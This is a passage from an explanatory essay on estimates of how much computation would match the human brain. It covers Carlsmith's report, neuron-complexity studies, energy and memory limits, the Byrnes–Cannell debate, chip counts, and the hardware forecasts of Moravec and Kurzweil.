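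The brain also sends signals in other ways, some of which clearly affect behavior, but they matter for the estimate only if they would add a lot to the total. Neuropeptides, a family of slow chemical messengers, probably wouldn't, since a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of them. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons, but each uses only about 3% as much energy. Electrical synapses, which let current flow directly between cells, are harder to dismiss. A model might have to update them every millisecond, and they would then require as much computation as ordinary synapses unless there were about 1,000 times fewer of them. Textbooks describe them as much rarer, but Carlsmith doesn't give a count. He relies mostly on the fact that neuroscientists treat them as minor.

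### Whether a single neuron is more like a whole network

The most serious challenge to these figures is a study that David Beniaguev and colleagues first released in 2019 and published in Neuron in 2021. They fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. Small networks failed, but one with seven layers of 128 channels each succeeded. It performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for every millisecond of the neuron's activity. That comes to 2e10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2e21 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons, 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

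Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. Their response to a chemical signal also depends on the voltage around them, so the effect of one input depends on which other inputs arrive nearby. When the researchers removed this mechanism from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith replies that predicting a neuron may take much more computation than the neuron usefully contributes. Similarly, it can take a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but that doesn't mean a hurricane can do what a supercomputer does. He adds that the brain may not need spikes to be accurate to the millisecond, and that Beniaguev's team said a smaller network might be able to do the same job.

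In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues showed that a smaller network could indeed match the same simulated cell. Their Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, which has slowly fading internal memories and combines its inputs in two stages, does so with fewer than 10,000 learned parameters. At two FLOP per parameter every millisecond, that is about 2e7 FLOP/s per neuron and 2e18 FLOP/s for the brain. The better model cut the estimate by a factor of about 1,000, but the new estimate is still 20 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

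Beniaguev's team also proposed a direct test: teaching a living neuron a task that a network of this kind can do, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that neurons are powerful computers. Christiano was very skeptical that a single neuron could do this.

Dario Amodei, who was advising Open Philanthropy at the time, argued that the shape of the dendrites limits how much computation they can add. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP and applying a nonlinear function to the total takes perhaps 10 more, or 1,010 in all. If the inputs instead arrive on ten branches, and each branch applies its own nonlinear function to the sum of its 100 inputs, the branches take 10 × 110 = 1,100 FLOP. The cell body takes another 20 to combine the results, which brings the total to 1,120, only about 11% more. A dendritic tree can't have more branching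 points than inputs, so even the most elaborate one would take only about 11 times as much computation as a neuron without branches.

This argument is good if the model adds up all 1,000 inputs at every step, but much weaker when combined with Carlsmith's own way of counting. At one spike per second per synapse, 1,000 synapses receive only one spike per millisecond in total, so the additions take about one FLOP per millisecond. If the model also has to recalculate 100 branches every millisecond, the compute required rises at least a hundredfold. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and considers dendrites the biggest uncertainty in the compute needed for firing.

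Recent evidence from real brains favors simple models of neurons. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (Lynn, 2025) tested how well a neuron's activity can be predicted from its relationship with each input separately, ignoring effects that depend on combinations of inputs. Across several brain regions and species, these separate relationships explained most of the variability in activity. The resulting models are equivalent to logistic artificial neurons, which add up weighted inputs and pass the total through an S-shaped curve. If computing the curve takes 10 FLOP and each neuron's model does this 100 times a second, modeling firing takes 1e14 FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is a tenth of what the Izhikevich model requires, which Carlsmith considered a decent default.

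The rest of the variability may still matter. Stephen Baccus, who studies the retina, warned Carlsmith that a model can score well on average and still miss the tiger hiding in the bushes. Lynn's result doesn't directly contradict Beniaguev's, because a neuron could look simple in recordings of its activity but complicated when someone tries to predict its exact voltage. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) is mainly about this dependence on resolution, which it compares to the way a coastline gets longer the more closely one measures it. For forecasting, the coarser description is probably more relevant, because the aim is to reproduce what the brain achieves rather than every fluctuation in voltage.

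Even if neurons are complicated, an AI's units may not need to be. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) builds networks from units based on Spieler's model and varies the units' number and complexity independently. When the total number of learned parameters is fixed, using more complicated units means using fewer of them. An engineer may therefore be able to replace complicated neurons with a larger number of simple units, though nobody knows how many it would take to replace those in a whole brain.

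### Why copying a brain costs more than matching it

Many of the estimates far above Carlsmith's measure something different. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, estimated the compute needed to emulate a brain, which means running a copy of it in software. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the three levels of detail that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found most plausible. A copy that follows the spikes of every neuron would need 1e18 FLOP/s. One that also follows the electrical state of each part of a neuron would need 1e22, and one that includes the brain's metabolic chemistry would need 1e25. Sandberg and Bostrom's full list runs from 1e15, for a model of groups of neurons, to 1e43, for one that tracks individual molecules.

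These figures differ because they assume programs that copy the brain in different amounts of detail. Someone who doesn't understand how a brain works has to copy everything that might matter, and update the copy often enough to keep it accurate. Even a simulation at the level of spikes needs 1e18 FLOP/s to update 1e15 synapses 1,000 times a second, at one FLOP per update. A program that only has to perform the same tasks as the brain can skip any step that doesn't affect the result.

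Treating a computer chip as if it were a brain shows how large the gap might be. The V100 has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate that it performs 2e19 FLOP/s. It actually performs 1e14, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Programmers found a similar gap when they simulated the transistors of the 6502, a processor used in early home computers. Their simulation ran at a thousandth of the original chip's speed on a computer with a clock about 1,000 times faster.

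There are signs that the brain could be simplified too. One study found that about ten variables describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. Some of the duplication probably makes up for unreliable cells, a problem that digital computers hardly have. Carlsmith writes that he would investigate such simplifications next if he had more time. They could bring the estimate below 1e13, but we don't know how neurons produce thought, as we do with transistors and arithmetic. The saving could therefore be a factor of ten or a million, and a model that leaves out the wrong details won't work.

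(The cerebellum offers a smaller saving than one might expect. It holds about 80% of the brain's neurons, and a few people born without one have reportedly had almost normal intelligence. But it uses less than 10% of the brain's energy, and people without it often have trouble with movement and sometimes with thinking.)

### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

If we can already program a computer to do what one part of the brain does, we can avoid deciding which biological details matter. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. Moravec applied it to the retina, the thin layer of tissue at the back of the eye that begins to process what we see. It sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibers. Moravec assumed that each fiber reports on edges and movement in one small patch of the scene, ten times a second. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an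 edge or a movement took about 100 calculations. The retina therefore performs

1e6 fibers × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 1e9 calculations per second.

He took the brain to be about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina and rounded this up to 100,000, which gives 1e14 calculations per second for the whole brain. He used this figure to forecast when computers would match the brain.

The result depends heavily on how the retina's computation is scaled up to the whole brain. Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams, but Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams. By Sarpeshkar's figure, a 1,500-gram brain weighs 3,750 times as much as the retina, and the estimate falls to about 4e12. The brain has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses as the retina, so scaling by synapses instead can give an estimate as high as 1e15.

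The retina also does more than Moravec allowed for. It anticipates where a moving object will be, adjusts to different levels of light, signals when an expected stimulus doesn't appear, and suppresses blur when the eyes jump. Neural networks trained to predict the retina's spikes need about 1e7 to 1e8 FLOP/s for each output cell, or 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for the whole retina. Scaling this up to the brain gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s.

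Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that his main range is too low, with good reason. One of these networks uses about 2e10 FLOP/s to predict the output of a patch of retina from a 50-by-50-pixel image. A good image classifier can recognize the objects in ten much larger images a second with half as much computation. The networks that predict spikes therefore probably use far more computation than the retina's task requires.

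The retina is also not a typical piece of brain. It learns little, and information passes through it almost entirely in one direction, so the rest of the brain might need more computation per gram. Moravec argued that the rest of the brain needs less, because vision is so important that evolution would have packed the retina unusually tightly with computation. There isn't much evidence for either view.

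The visual cortex, which processes signals from the eye, is more like the rest of the brain. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier from 2019, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person and uses 1e9 FLOP per image. People can recognize about ten images a second, so the classifier would need 1e10 FLOP/s to match that rate. Carlsmith needs two more numbers to turn this into an estimate for the whole brain.

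One is the share of the brain that does this job. His middle guess is that the visual cortex has 1–10% of the brain's neurons and devotes 1% of its capacity to this kind of classification, which makes 0.01–0.1% of the brain. The other is how much larger the network would have to be to match people fully, since classifiers make mistakes on unusual images that people would not make. Here his middle guess is 100 times larger. At the upper end of the share, the brain would need

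1e10 × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 1e15 FLOP/s,

and at the lower end it would need 1e16. Other guesses give anything from 1e13 to 3e17.

Carlsmith admits that these inputs are largely made up. Neurons in the visual cortex respond to many things besides images, including an animal's own movements. In one study of monkeys, what the animal saw explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons. The share of the cortex that performs classification may not be a meaningful quantity. Carlsmith compares it to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" The estimate also depends on the choice of task. A network from about the same time that also marks where each object is in the picture uses 300 times as much computation per image, so starting from it would raise the estimate accordingly.

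The engineer Eric Drexler made similar comparisons with other skills. A speech recognition system used 1e9 FLOP/s, and he assumed that the same task takes at least 0.1% of the brain, which gives at most 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A translation system used 1e11 FLOP/s for a task that he assumed takes 1% of the brain, which gives 1e13 FLOP/s. He concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic capacity. These results are consistent with the estimate from counting spikes, but the assumptions are so flexible that the agreement is fairly weak evidence.

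### A limit from the brain's energy supply

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information always produces heat. Erasing a bit means that a memory which could have held either a 0 or a 1 ends up in the same state regardless. This reduces the number of states the computer could be in, and the second law of thermodynamics requires a compensating increase in disorder outside it. The smallest amount of energy that the computer must give off is

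k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3e-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 20 ÷ 3e-21 = 7e21 bits per second.

An ordinary FLOP erases bits because it takes two numbers and leaves one. With 8-bit numbers, it erases at least 8 bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's power could perform about 9e20 such operations a second. Today's circuits for multiplying two 8-bit numbers erase about 512 bits per multiplication, which would lower the limit to around 1e19. If the brain worked by doing FLOP of this kind, a computer would not need to exceed this limit to match it.

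But the limit applies to erasures, and the brain could in principle compute without erasing much. A computer that keeps enough information to run every step backward need not erase anything. Factoring is an extreme example. The product of two prime numbers determines the primes, so going from the product to the primes loses no information, yet a conventional computer may need an enormous number of FLOP to do it. If the brain could solve problems like this with few erasures, a machine might need more than 7e21 FLOP/s to match it.

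To close this gap, Carlsmith needs two further assumptions: that a useful step of computation in the brain uses at least as much energy as erasing one bit, and that one FLOP is enough to replace that step. He finds both plausible because the brain uses far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. A single spike in the cortex releases more than 1e10 times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. A molecule of ATP, which powers cells, releases about 36 times that minimum when used. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP. Since the brain uses at most about 2e20 ATP molecules per second, that would lower the limit to 2e19 FLOP/s. Reversible computing would also require extremely precise, low-friction hardware, whereas brain cells are large, warm and noisy.

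These arguments make the ceiling believable, but they depend much more on how wasteful the brain is than on Landauer's principle. The ceiling is also too high to help much with a forecast. However, two of Sandberg and Bostrom's three emulation levels, 1e22 and 1e25 FLOP/s, are above it, so a detailed copy of the brain could easily require more computation than the brain performs.

### An estimate from communication

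Designers try to balance how fast a computer calculates with how fast it moves data. AI Impacts, a research group, used this balance to estimate the brain's computation from its communication. It expressed communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the rate at which a computer can follow links in a large random network. If each neuron is a point in the network and each synapse is a link, a spike crossing a synapse counts as one traversal. By this measure, the brain runs at 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS. AI Impacts found that eight supercomputers typically performed about 530 FLOP/s per TEPS. Applying the same ratio to the brain gives roughly 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

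In effect, this method assigns 530 FLOP to every spike at a synapse, while Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. It starts from the same count of spikes, so it is not really an independent check. AI Impacts also hadn't investigated whether brains and supercomputers are likely to have similar ratios.

Comparing the brain's communication with a GPU's gives a much lower estimate. Christiano estimated that the brain moves about 1e11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 1e9 over longer distances. A V100 GPU moves 1e12 bytes per second on the chip and 3e11 to and from other chips. If the brain compares no better with a V100 in calculation than in communication, it performs at most about 1e14 FLOP/s. But matching the brain's memory, at one byte per synapse, would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform at least 3e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check these figures closely and gives them little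 weight.

### What Carlsmith concluded

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough for a computer to match the human brain at any intellectual task, given the right software, which he warns may be very hard to write. That leaves a chance of up to nearly 50% that 1e15 FLOP/s is too little. He puts the probability that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required below 10%.

In his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith adds that he finds the reasons for going below his main range of 1e13 to 1e17 more convincing than those for going above it. Byrnes's preferred figure of 1e14 is well inside that range. Carlsmith also warns that the experts he spoke to may not be typical, since people who agree to discuss the question may be more sympathetic to low estimates. Several declined to commit themselves or took much higher figures seriously.

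Lynn's findings and the smaller model of Beniaguev's neuron both appeared after Carlsmith's report, and they make 1e15 somewhat more plausible. They don't justify a much narrower range, because neither addresses how the brain learns. The range is equivalent to between a hundredth of an H100 chip and about a hundred H100s, if the chips run at full speed and have enough memory.

The condition about software is hard to meet. The roundworm C. elegans has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Even with the compute-intensive Hodgkin–Huxley model, simulating all 302 neurons would take less than 4e8 FLOP/s, which an ordinary phone can supply.

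## Adjusting the estimate for software that does not copy the brain

Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s is a guess at how much compute would be enough to match the brain, given the right program. A human-level AI might need much less if its program is better than the brain's at the work people care about, or much more if the first people to build one don't find a program as good as the brain's. Forecasters who don't expect AI to copy the brain have to decide whether to raise or lower the figure, and by how much.

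The usual reason for lowering the estimate is that the brain didn't evolve to do mathematics or programming. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) compares this to a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it only plays Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of the game's blocks. It does a couple of operations a second, however fast the computer is. If people play chess or do algebra in a similarly roundabout way, a program written for those tasks could need far less compute than a brain.

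The usual reason for raising the estimate is that evolution had a very long time to tune the brain, and programmers have to repeat that work or make up for it with more computing power. Byrnes finds neither this argument nor the one for lowering the estimate very convincing. He thinks the brain's basic method is hard to beat, and that leaving out irrelevant jobs such as smell would only about halve the estimate. Better-suited hardware might lower it more. He thinks the cerebellum, for example, mostly compensates for slow nerve signals, which aren't a problem for chips.

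### From spikes to one gaming card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes asks how much compute it would take to run an AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. In January 2023 he gave a 75% chance that a gaming PC with one RTX 4090, a high-end consumer card, could run it at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better.

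His estimate is for the compute needed three years after the method becomes widely known, when people have had time to make it efficient. A forecast of the first human-level AI should allow for a less efficient program. If better methods halved the compute needed every year, the first system would need eight times as much as one built three years later.

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes at synapses and chooses lower values. He uses 1e14 synapses, because Carlsmith's upper figure of 1e15 seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and from treating all neurons like the large ones in the cortex. Assuming 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and one FLOP per spike, he estimates that the brain performs 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, and an RTX 4090 is within that range at 8.3e13 FLOP/s.

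One FLOP per spike may even be an overestimate. In one theory of how cortical neurons work, synapses sit in clusters of about ten along a dendrite. If all ten receive a signal at once, the cluster produces a small local spike, and any one of these local spikes can affect the cell. A program could reproduce this with a logical AND within each cluster and a logical OR between clusters, which take less computation than multiplication. Byrnes treats this only as suggestive, since neurons are probably doing other things as well. A commenter who designs AI hardware objected that synapses vary in strength, so the program has to multiply and add for each one. The researcher known as Davidad argued for about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which gives 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain.

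Byrnes compares simulating neurons to multiplying numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. This gives the right answer but takes orders of magnitude longer than multiplying the numbers directly, which the laptop can do in a few clock cycles. He thinks that programmers who understood the brain's learning method could write it directly and save a factor of perhaps 100 in compute, though he admits that he offers no justification for this number.

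In December 2025 he added a real example. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, ordinary PCs running at 25 megahertz could imitate it well enough to make games playable, with a few patches to fix errors. A programmer who later tried to imitate it perfectly struggled to do so at full speed on a 3 gigahertz PC. Perfect imitation therefore took a clock speed about 120 times higher than playable imitation did.

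Like the simulation of the 6502 processor, these examples show how wasteful exact copying can be, but not how much waste remains in an estimate based on the brain. A model with one FLOP per spike already leaves out nearly all of the cell's chemistry, so it resembles a transistor simulation much less than a detailed copy of a neuron would. If Byrnes applied his factor of 100 to it anyway, he would get 1e11 to 1e12 FLOP/s, but he settles on 1e14 as a cautious upper limit and keeps the factor as a safety margin. That is reasonable if researchers find something like the brain's method. His biggest worry is that they will miss an important principle and make up for it with scale, in which case even 1e14 could be much too low.

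### Memory

A chip can only do arithmetic on numbers it has fetched from memory. Since the 1940s, most computers have had separate processors and memory, and AI work puts heavy traffic on the link between them, a problem called the "von Neumann bottleneck", as the University of Edinburgh's *Neuromorphic Computing* explains. The brain largely avoids this problem because its synapses both store information and calculate with it.

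An RTX 4090 can fetch about 1e12 bytes per second. If each weight in a network takes up one byte, and the card uses it once, for one multiplication and one addition, the card performs only 2e12 FLOP/s. That is about 2% of its maximum, and it is idle the rest of the time. Companies avoid this by running many conversations together, fetching each weight once and using it for all of them. With 40 conversations, the card would be close to its full speed. A gaming PC running a single mind can't spread each fetch over many conversations.

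Byrnes thinks the card would still be fast enough, because he believes that people store surprisingly little. He estimates the amount from GPT-3.

1. GPT-3's weights take up 700 GB at full precision, and engineers could probably compress them to 100 GB without losing much.
2. If GPT-3 holds about 100 times as much knowledge of language and general facts as a person, as he guesses, a person's share is about 1 GB.
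3. At least a tenth or so of the cortex stores knowledge of this kind, so the whole cortex stores about 10 GB.

A person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB. Byrnes thinks this estimate is, if anything, too high. An RTX 4090 could read all 10 GB 100 times a second.

Spread over 1e14 synapses, 10 GB is only about 0.001 bits per synapse. Byrnes finds this surprising but offers some explanations. Each small patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn for itself how to detect edges, whereas convolution lets an artificial network learn it once. The brain may also need 1,000 synapses for a single fact that it uses in 1,000 different calculations.

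The 100-fold comparison with GPT-3 is the weakest step. One commenter objected that it assumes a language model from 2022 already had all the information that human-level language requires, and whether it did is the hardest part of the question. Byrnes thinks people outperformed the model because they were better at working out how to do unfamiliar tasks, and that this ability requires little stored information. He may be right, but neither he nor the commenter could cite a measurement.

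Byrnes weakened his claim because of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The commenter Gunnar Zarncke pointed out that, at a megabyte each, these books come to 9 GB. Byrnes thinks efficient storage could shrink this to about 3 GB, but Peek also memorized phone books, which are harder to compress, and he may have remembered what the pages looked like. In June 2024 Byrnes wrote that he was much more comfortable with an upper limit of 100 GB.

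Peek is better evidence of how much a brain can store than of how much memory intelligence requires, since most scientists couldn't recite a single book. But if a human-level AI does need 100 GB, only 24 GB would fit in an RTX 4090's memory, and the other 76 GB would have to go in the PC's main memory. The card can fetch data from there at only about 30 GB per second, so reading those 76 GB once would take about two and a half seconds.

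Byrnes replies that people don't search everything they know each time they have a thought. Someone may see nothing familiar in a painting until a friend mentions a silly drawing from eighth grade. Most memories seem to stay inactive until something prompts them, and an AI that worked the same way would rarely need the slow link.

Byrnes made a second correction in 2024. A network usually needs much more capacity to learn than to store what it has learned. Byrnes suggests that the extra capacity holds a huge number of hypotheses about the world, nearly all wrong, in case evidence builds up for one of them. Human-level AI would have to keep learning after its initial training, so it would still need some of this capacity. He guesses that the brain uses these hypotheses less than 1% of the time, and that a program could do the rest of its thinking with a compact copy of what it believes.

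Neither correction changed his 75% estimate, which seems too high a probability that one card is enough. If arithmetic and memory are independent requirements, he would have to be about 87% sure that the card meets each one, and 100 GB is enough memory only if an untested guess about dormant memories is right.

### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI hardware, thinks that training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 GPUs (chips like the RTX 4090) because of memory, even if a single GPU could do the arithmetic. Counting synapses gives a similar number. At one byte each, 1e14 synapses take up 100 TB, and 1,000 data-center GPUs with 80 GB each hold 80 TB.

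Byrnes replies that the brain's knowledge would fit in far less space. Cannell objects that compressing it would require more computation. Multiplication is an example of this trade-off. A table of every product of two three-digit numbers has almost a million entries, but finding an answer takes one step. The rules for long multiplication fit on a page, but applying them takes a dozen steps or more. If the brain uses its enormous number of synapses like the table, a program that compresses the same knowledge into 10 GB might need much more than 1e14 FLOP/s.

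Byrnes thinks this is unlikely because, by his figures, GPT-3 is much smaller than the brain and uses less computation per thought. But the comparison was so rough that it could have gone either way, and GPT-3 was far below human level. Byrnes lowered his probabilities a little after reading Cannell's criticism.

Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, estimates that a GPU can do 100 to 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations as memory operations per second. According to a comment under Byrnes's post, probably also by Cannell, a brain-sized network would need 100 RTX 4090s if it had to fetch a byte for each of 1e14 operations a second, since each card fetches 1e12 bytes a second. (Those cards would hold only 2.4 TB in total, so storing a byte for every synapse would take about 4,200 cards.) The comment adds that padding the brain's sparse connections with zeros to suit a GPU,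 and updating everything 100 times a second, would take 1e17 FLOP/s.

Cannell's argument is strong if the program resembles the brain's network, connection by connection. Byrnes expects programmers to find a more convenient form. He suggests that a group of 100 neurons in the cortex might do one fairly simple job that a GPU could do in a few clock cycles. Nobody can check this until somebody works out what the group does.

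### The rival figures on one scale

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has suggested much lower numbers. He thinks a superintelligence could probably write a human-level program for a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He says people might eventually get one to run on a home computer from 1995, though it could take them a hundred or a thousand years to get close. Byrnes could find no written justification for either claim.

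The claim about the 286 is hard to believe. A program that processes a 320-by-240-pixel image ten times a second, with 18 operations per pixel, needs about 14 million operations a second. A fast 286 has only 12.5 million clock cycles a second, and each operation takes several. A clever program could skip most of the pixels, so vision alone doesn't rule out the 286. But a 286 can use at most 16 MB of memory, and Byrnes doubts that anyone could fit enough knowledge of the world into that. In any case, a program that takes centuries to write has little bearing on a forecast for the next few decades.

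Paul Christiano made a more useful comparison in 2018, when he said that a superhuman chess player needs a brain much smaller than an insect's. Byrnes checked this and found it plausible, since a network like AlphaZero's probably has fewer than 50 million weights, while a honeybee has around a billion synapses. This compares only size, and AlphaZero also runs its network thousands of times per move. Christiano thought science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. He found it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for research, would easily beat people at research.

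Metaculus forecasters have given much higher estimates. Aguirre (2019), in *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, asked them how much compute a system that thinks at human speed would need. The system could be an emulated brain, an AI that passes a strong Turing test or anything else that matches human intelligence. In January 2023 Byrnes reported a median of 3e17 FLOP/s from 108 people, apparently on this question, for the compute needed five years after the first such system. He thought it was at least 3,000 times too high. The question's Metaculus page has since shown a median of 9.9e16 from 127 people, about a third of the 2023 figure, but the change means little because the forecasters disagree so much. When the median was 1.1e17, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 3.6e14 to 3.1e19.

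| Estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: a 286, programmed by a superintelligence | about 1e6 |
| Yudkowsky: a 1995 home computer, programmed by people | about 1e8 |
| A honeybee's brain, by Carlsmith's method, for comparison with chess | 1e8 to 1e11 |
| Byrnes | 1e14 |
| Carlsmith | 1e15 |
| Metaculus, latest value found | 9.9e16 |
| Metaculus, January 2023 | 3e17 |

Byrnes wondered whether the Metaculus figure was so high because its test is easier than his own. A huge language model might pass it by brute force, without the ideas that would make it efficient. Today's models make this explanation look doubtful. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) estimates that a leading model uses perhaps 4e11 FLOP per token. At ten tokens a second, Cannell's guess at the speed of human thought, that is 4e12 FLOP/s. The model would have to produce 250,000 tokens a second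 to use 1e17 FLOP/s. A thousand copies working together at 50 tokens a second each would use only 2e16 FLOP/s.

These models aren't human-level at everything, and they don't learn permanently as they work. Updating all their weights as they work would roughly triple the arithmetic, to about 1e13 FLOP/s, if the method were otherwise the same. So the evidence from language models favors Byrnes's and Carlsmith's estimates over the Metaculus median, at least for arithmetic. It gives less support to the idea that a single gaming card would be enough. If a leading model has 10 trillion weights, as one estimate for Claude Mythos suggests, it takes up 10 TB at one byte per weight, more than 400 times what an RTX 4090 can hold.

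A reasonable adjustment is therefore to use 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s for the arithmetic, but keep some probability on 1e17 or more in case the missing abilities need that much computation. Memory needs a separate estimate, and anything from 100 GB to 100 TB is still plausible.

### How many chips one mind needs

AI computing capacity is still often measured in H100s, Nvidia data-center chips from 2022. An H100 performs about 1e15 FLOP/s and reads about 3.3e12 bytes per second from memory. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI* lists its memory as 80 GB, compared with 192 GB for AMD's MI300X. Chips in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems have about 2.5 times the H100's arithmetic speed and a little over twice its memory, so the compute and storage figures below fall by a little more than half for those chips.

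The table gives the number of H100s needed to run one mind at human speed. The two middle columns include enough chips for both the arithmetic and the storage. The last column gives the number needed if every operation has to fetch a new byte from memory.

| Running compute (FLOP/s) | Arithmetic only | With 100 GB stored | With 100 TB stored | One byte fetched per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e14 | 0.1 | 2 | 1,250 | 30 |
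| 1e15 | 1 | 2 | 1,250 | 300 |
| 1e17 | 100 | 100 | 1,250 | 30,000 |
| 1e21 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 300 million |

Byrnes's original 10 GB would fill only an eighth of one chip's memory. Storing a byte for every synapse would take 1,250 chips, which would cost about $31 million at $25,000 each. A hobbyist couldn't afford that, but a large AI company easily could.

The 1,250 chips also have far more arithmetic capacity than one mind would use. At 1e15 FLOP/s each, they could run about 1,250 minds at once if the minds shared the same stored knowledge and the chips could use each byte they fetched for many minds. That would be about one chip per mind, even though running a single mind would still take all 1,250. Companies already serve language models this way. A discussion in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* cites DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, whose smallest recommended setup for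 generating text with its V3 model used 320 GPUs. If they were H800s, they had 25.6 TB of memory in total, many times what the model's weights take up.

The dispute between Byrnes and Cannell therefore matters less than it seems for the date of the first human-level AI, since the leading companies have far more than 1,250 chips. It matters more for how many other people could run a copy afterward. If a copy needed 1e21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was very probably more than enough, even the largest companies would struggle to run one. The 400,000 GB200 chips planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, are equivalent to about a million H100s and could run one copy at that speed.

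## Turning a compute requirement into a date

To turn a compute requirement into a date, a forecaster has to assume how fast the supply of compute will grow and how much someone will pay for it. The earliest forecasts were based only on the compute needed to run the system, and estimated when an affordable machine would be as fast as a brain. Later forecasts start from the compute needed to train the system, so their dates depend on the biggest machines anyone will pay for.

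### The year a cheap computer matches the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, took as the computing requirement the 1e14 instructions per second he had scaled up from the retina. He argued that machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which he took to mean about $1,000. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in the 2020s.

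Turning a compute requirement into a date takes only a starting point and a doubling time. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec mentions Apple's iBook, a $1,600 laptop from 1999 that executed more than 500 million instructions a second. Matching the brain would take a machine 200,000 times faster, or nearly 18 doublings. Moravec found that the capacity of computers had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Starting from the iBook, computers would match the brain in 2034, 2025 or 2017 at those respective rates.

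The hardware Moravec forecast in 1998 arrived on time. The RTX 4090 came out in 2022 with 8.3e13 FLOP/s and cost $1,600, or about $900 in 1998 money. That is very close to his forecast, though a FLOP isn't quite the same as one of his instructions.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast did much worse. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he set the requirement at 1e16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that by around 2020. At the RTX 4090's price, $1,000 buys about 5e13, or 1/200 of the requirement. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, $1,000 will buy the full amount around 2041.

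Kurzweil may turn out to have the better date for human-level AI. He predicted 2029, which now looks plausible. Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that machines would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, though he expected people to be able to afford computers that fast in the 2020s. Both men also had to guess about software, and that guess mattered more than the hardware.

The estimated requirement was also less stable than the price trend. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls estimating 1e12 operations per second in the 1970s. He says people thought this was horribly pessimistic, because AI researchers' computers managed 1e6. His later estimate was 100 times higher, which adds ten years at one doubling every 18 months.

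Moravec's biggest mistake was about who would pay. The fastest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of his target, but he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. Companies now spend far more than that on a single AI system because they can copy it as often as they like. Moravec saw this advantage himself, since he expected large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to do the learning once and pass it on to every robot sold. The same reasoning would have led him to base his forecast on when somebody could afford the factory computer.

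### Cotra's six anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She thought that a single system with this effect would have to automate a wide range of jobs or the hardest parts of research, so her target is close to human-level AI. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, then projected when somebody would be able to afford it.

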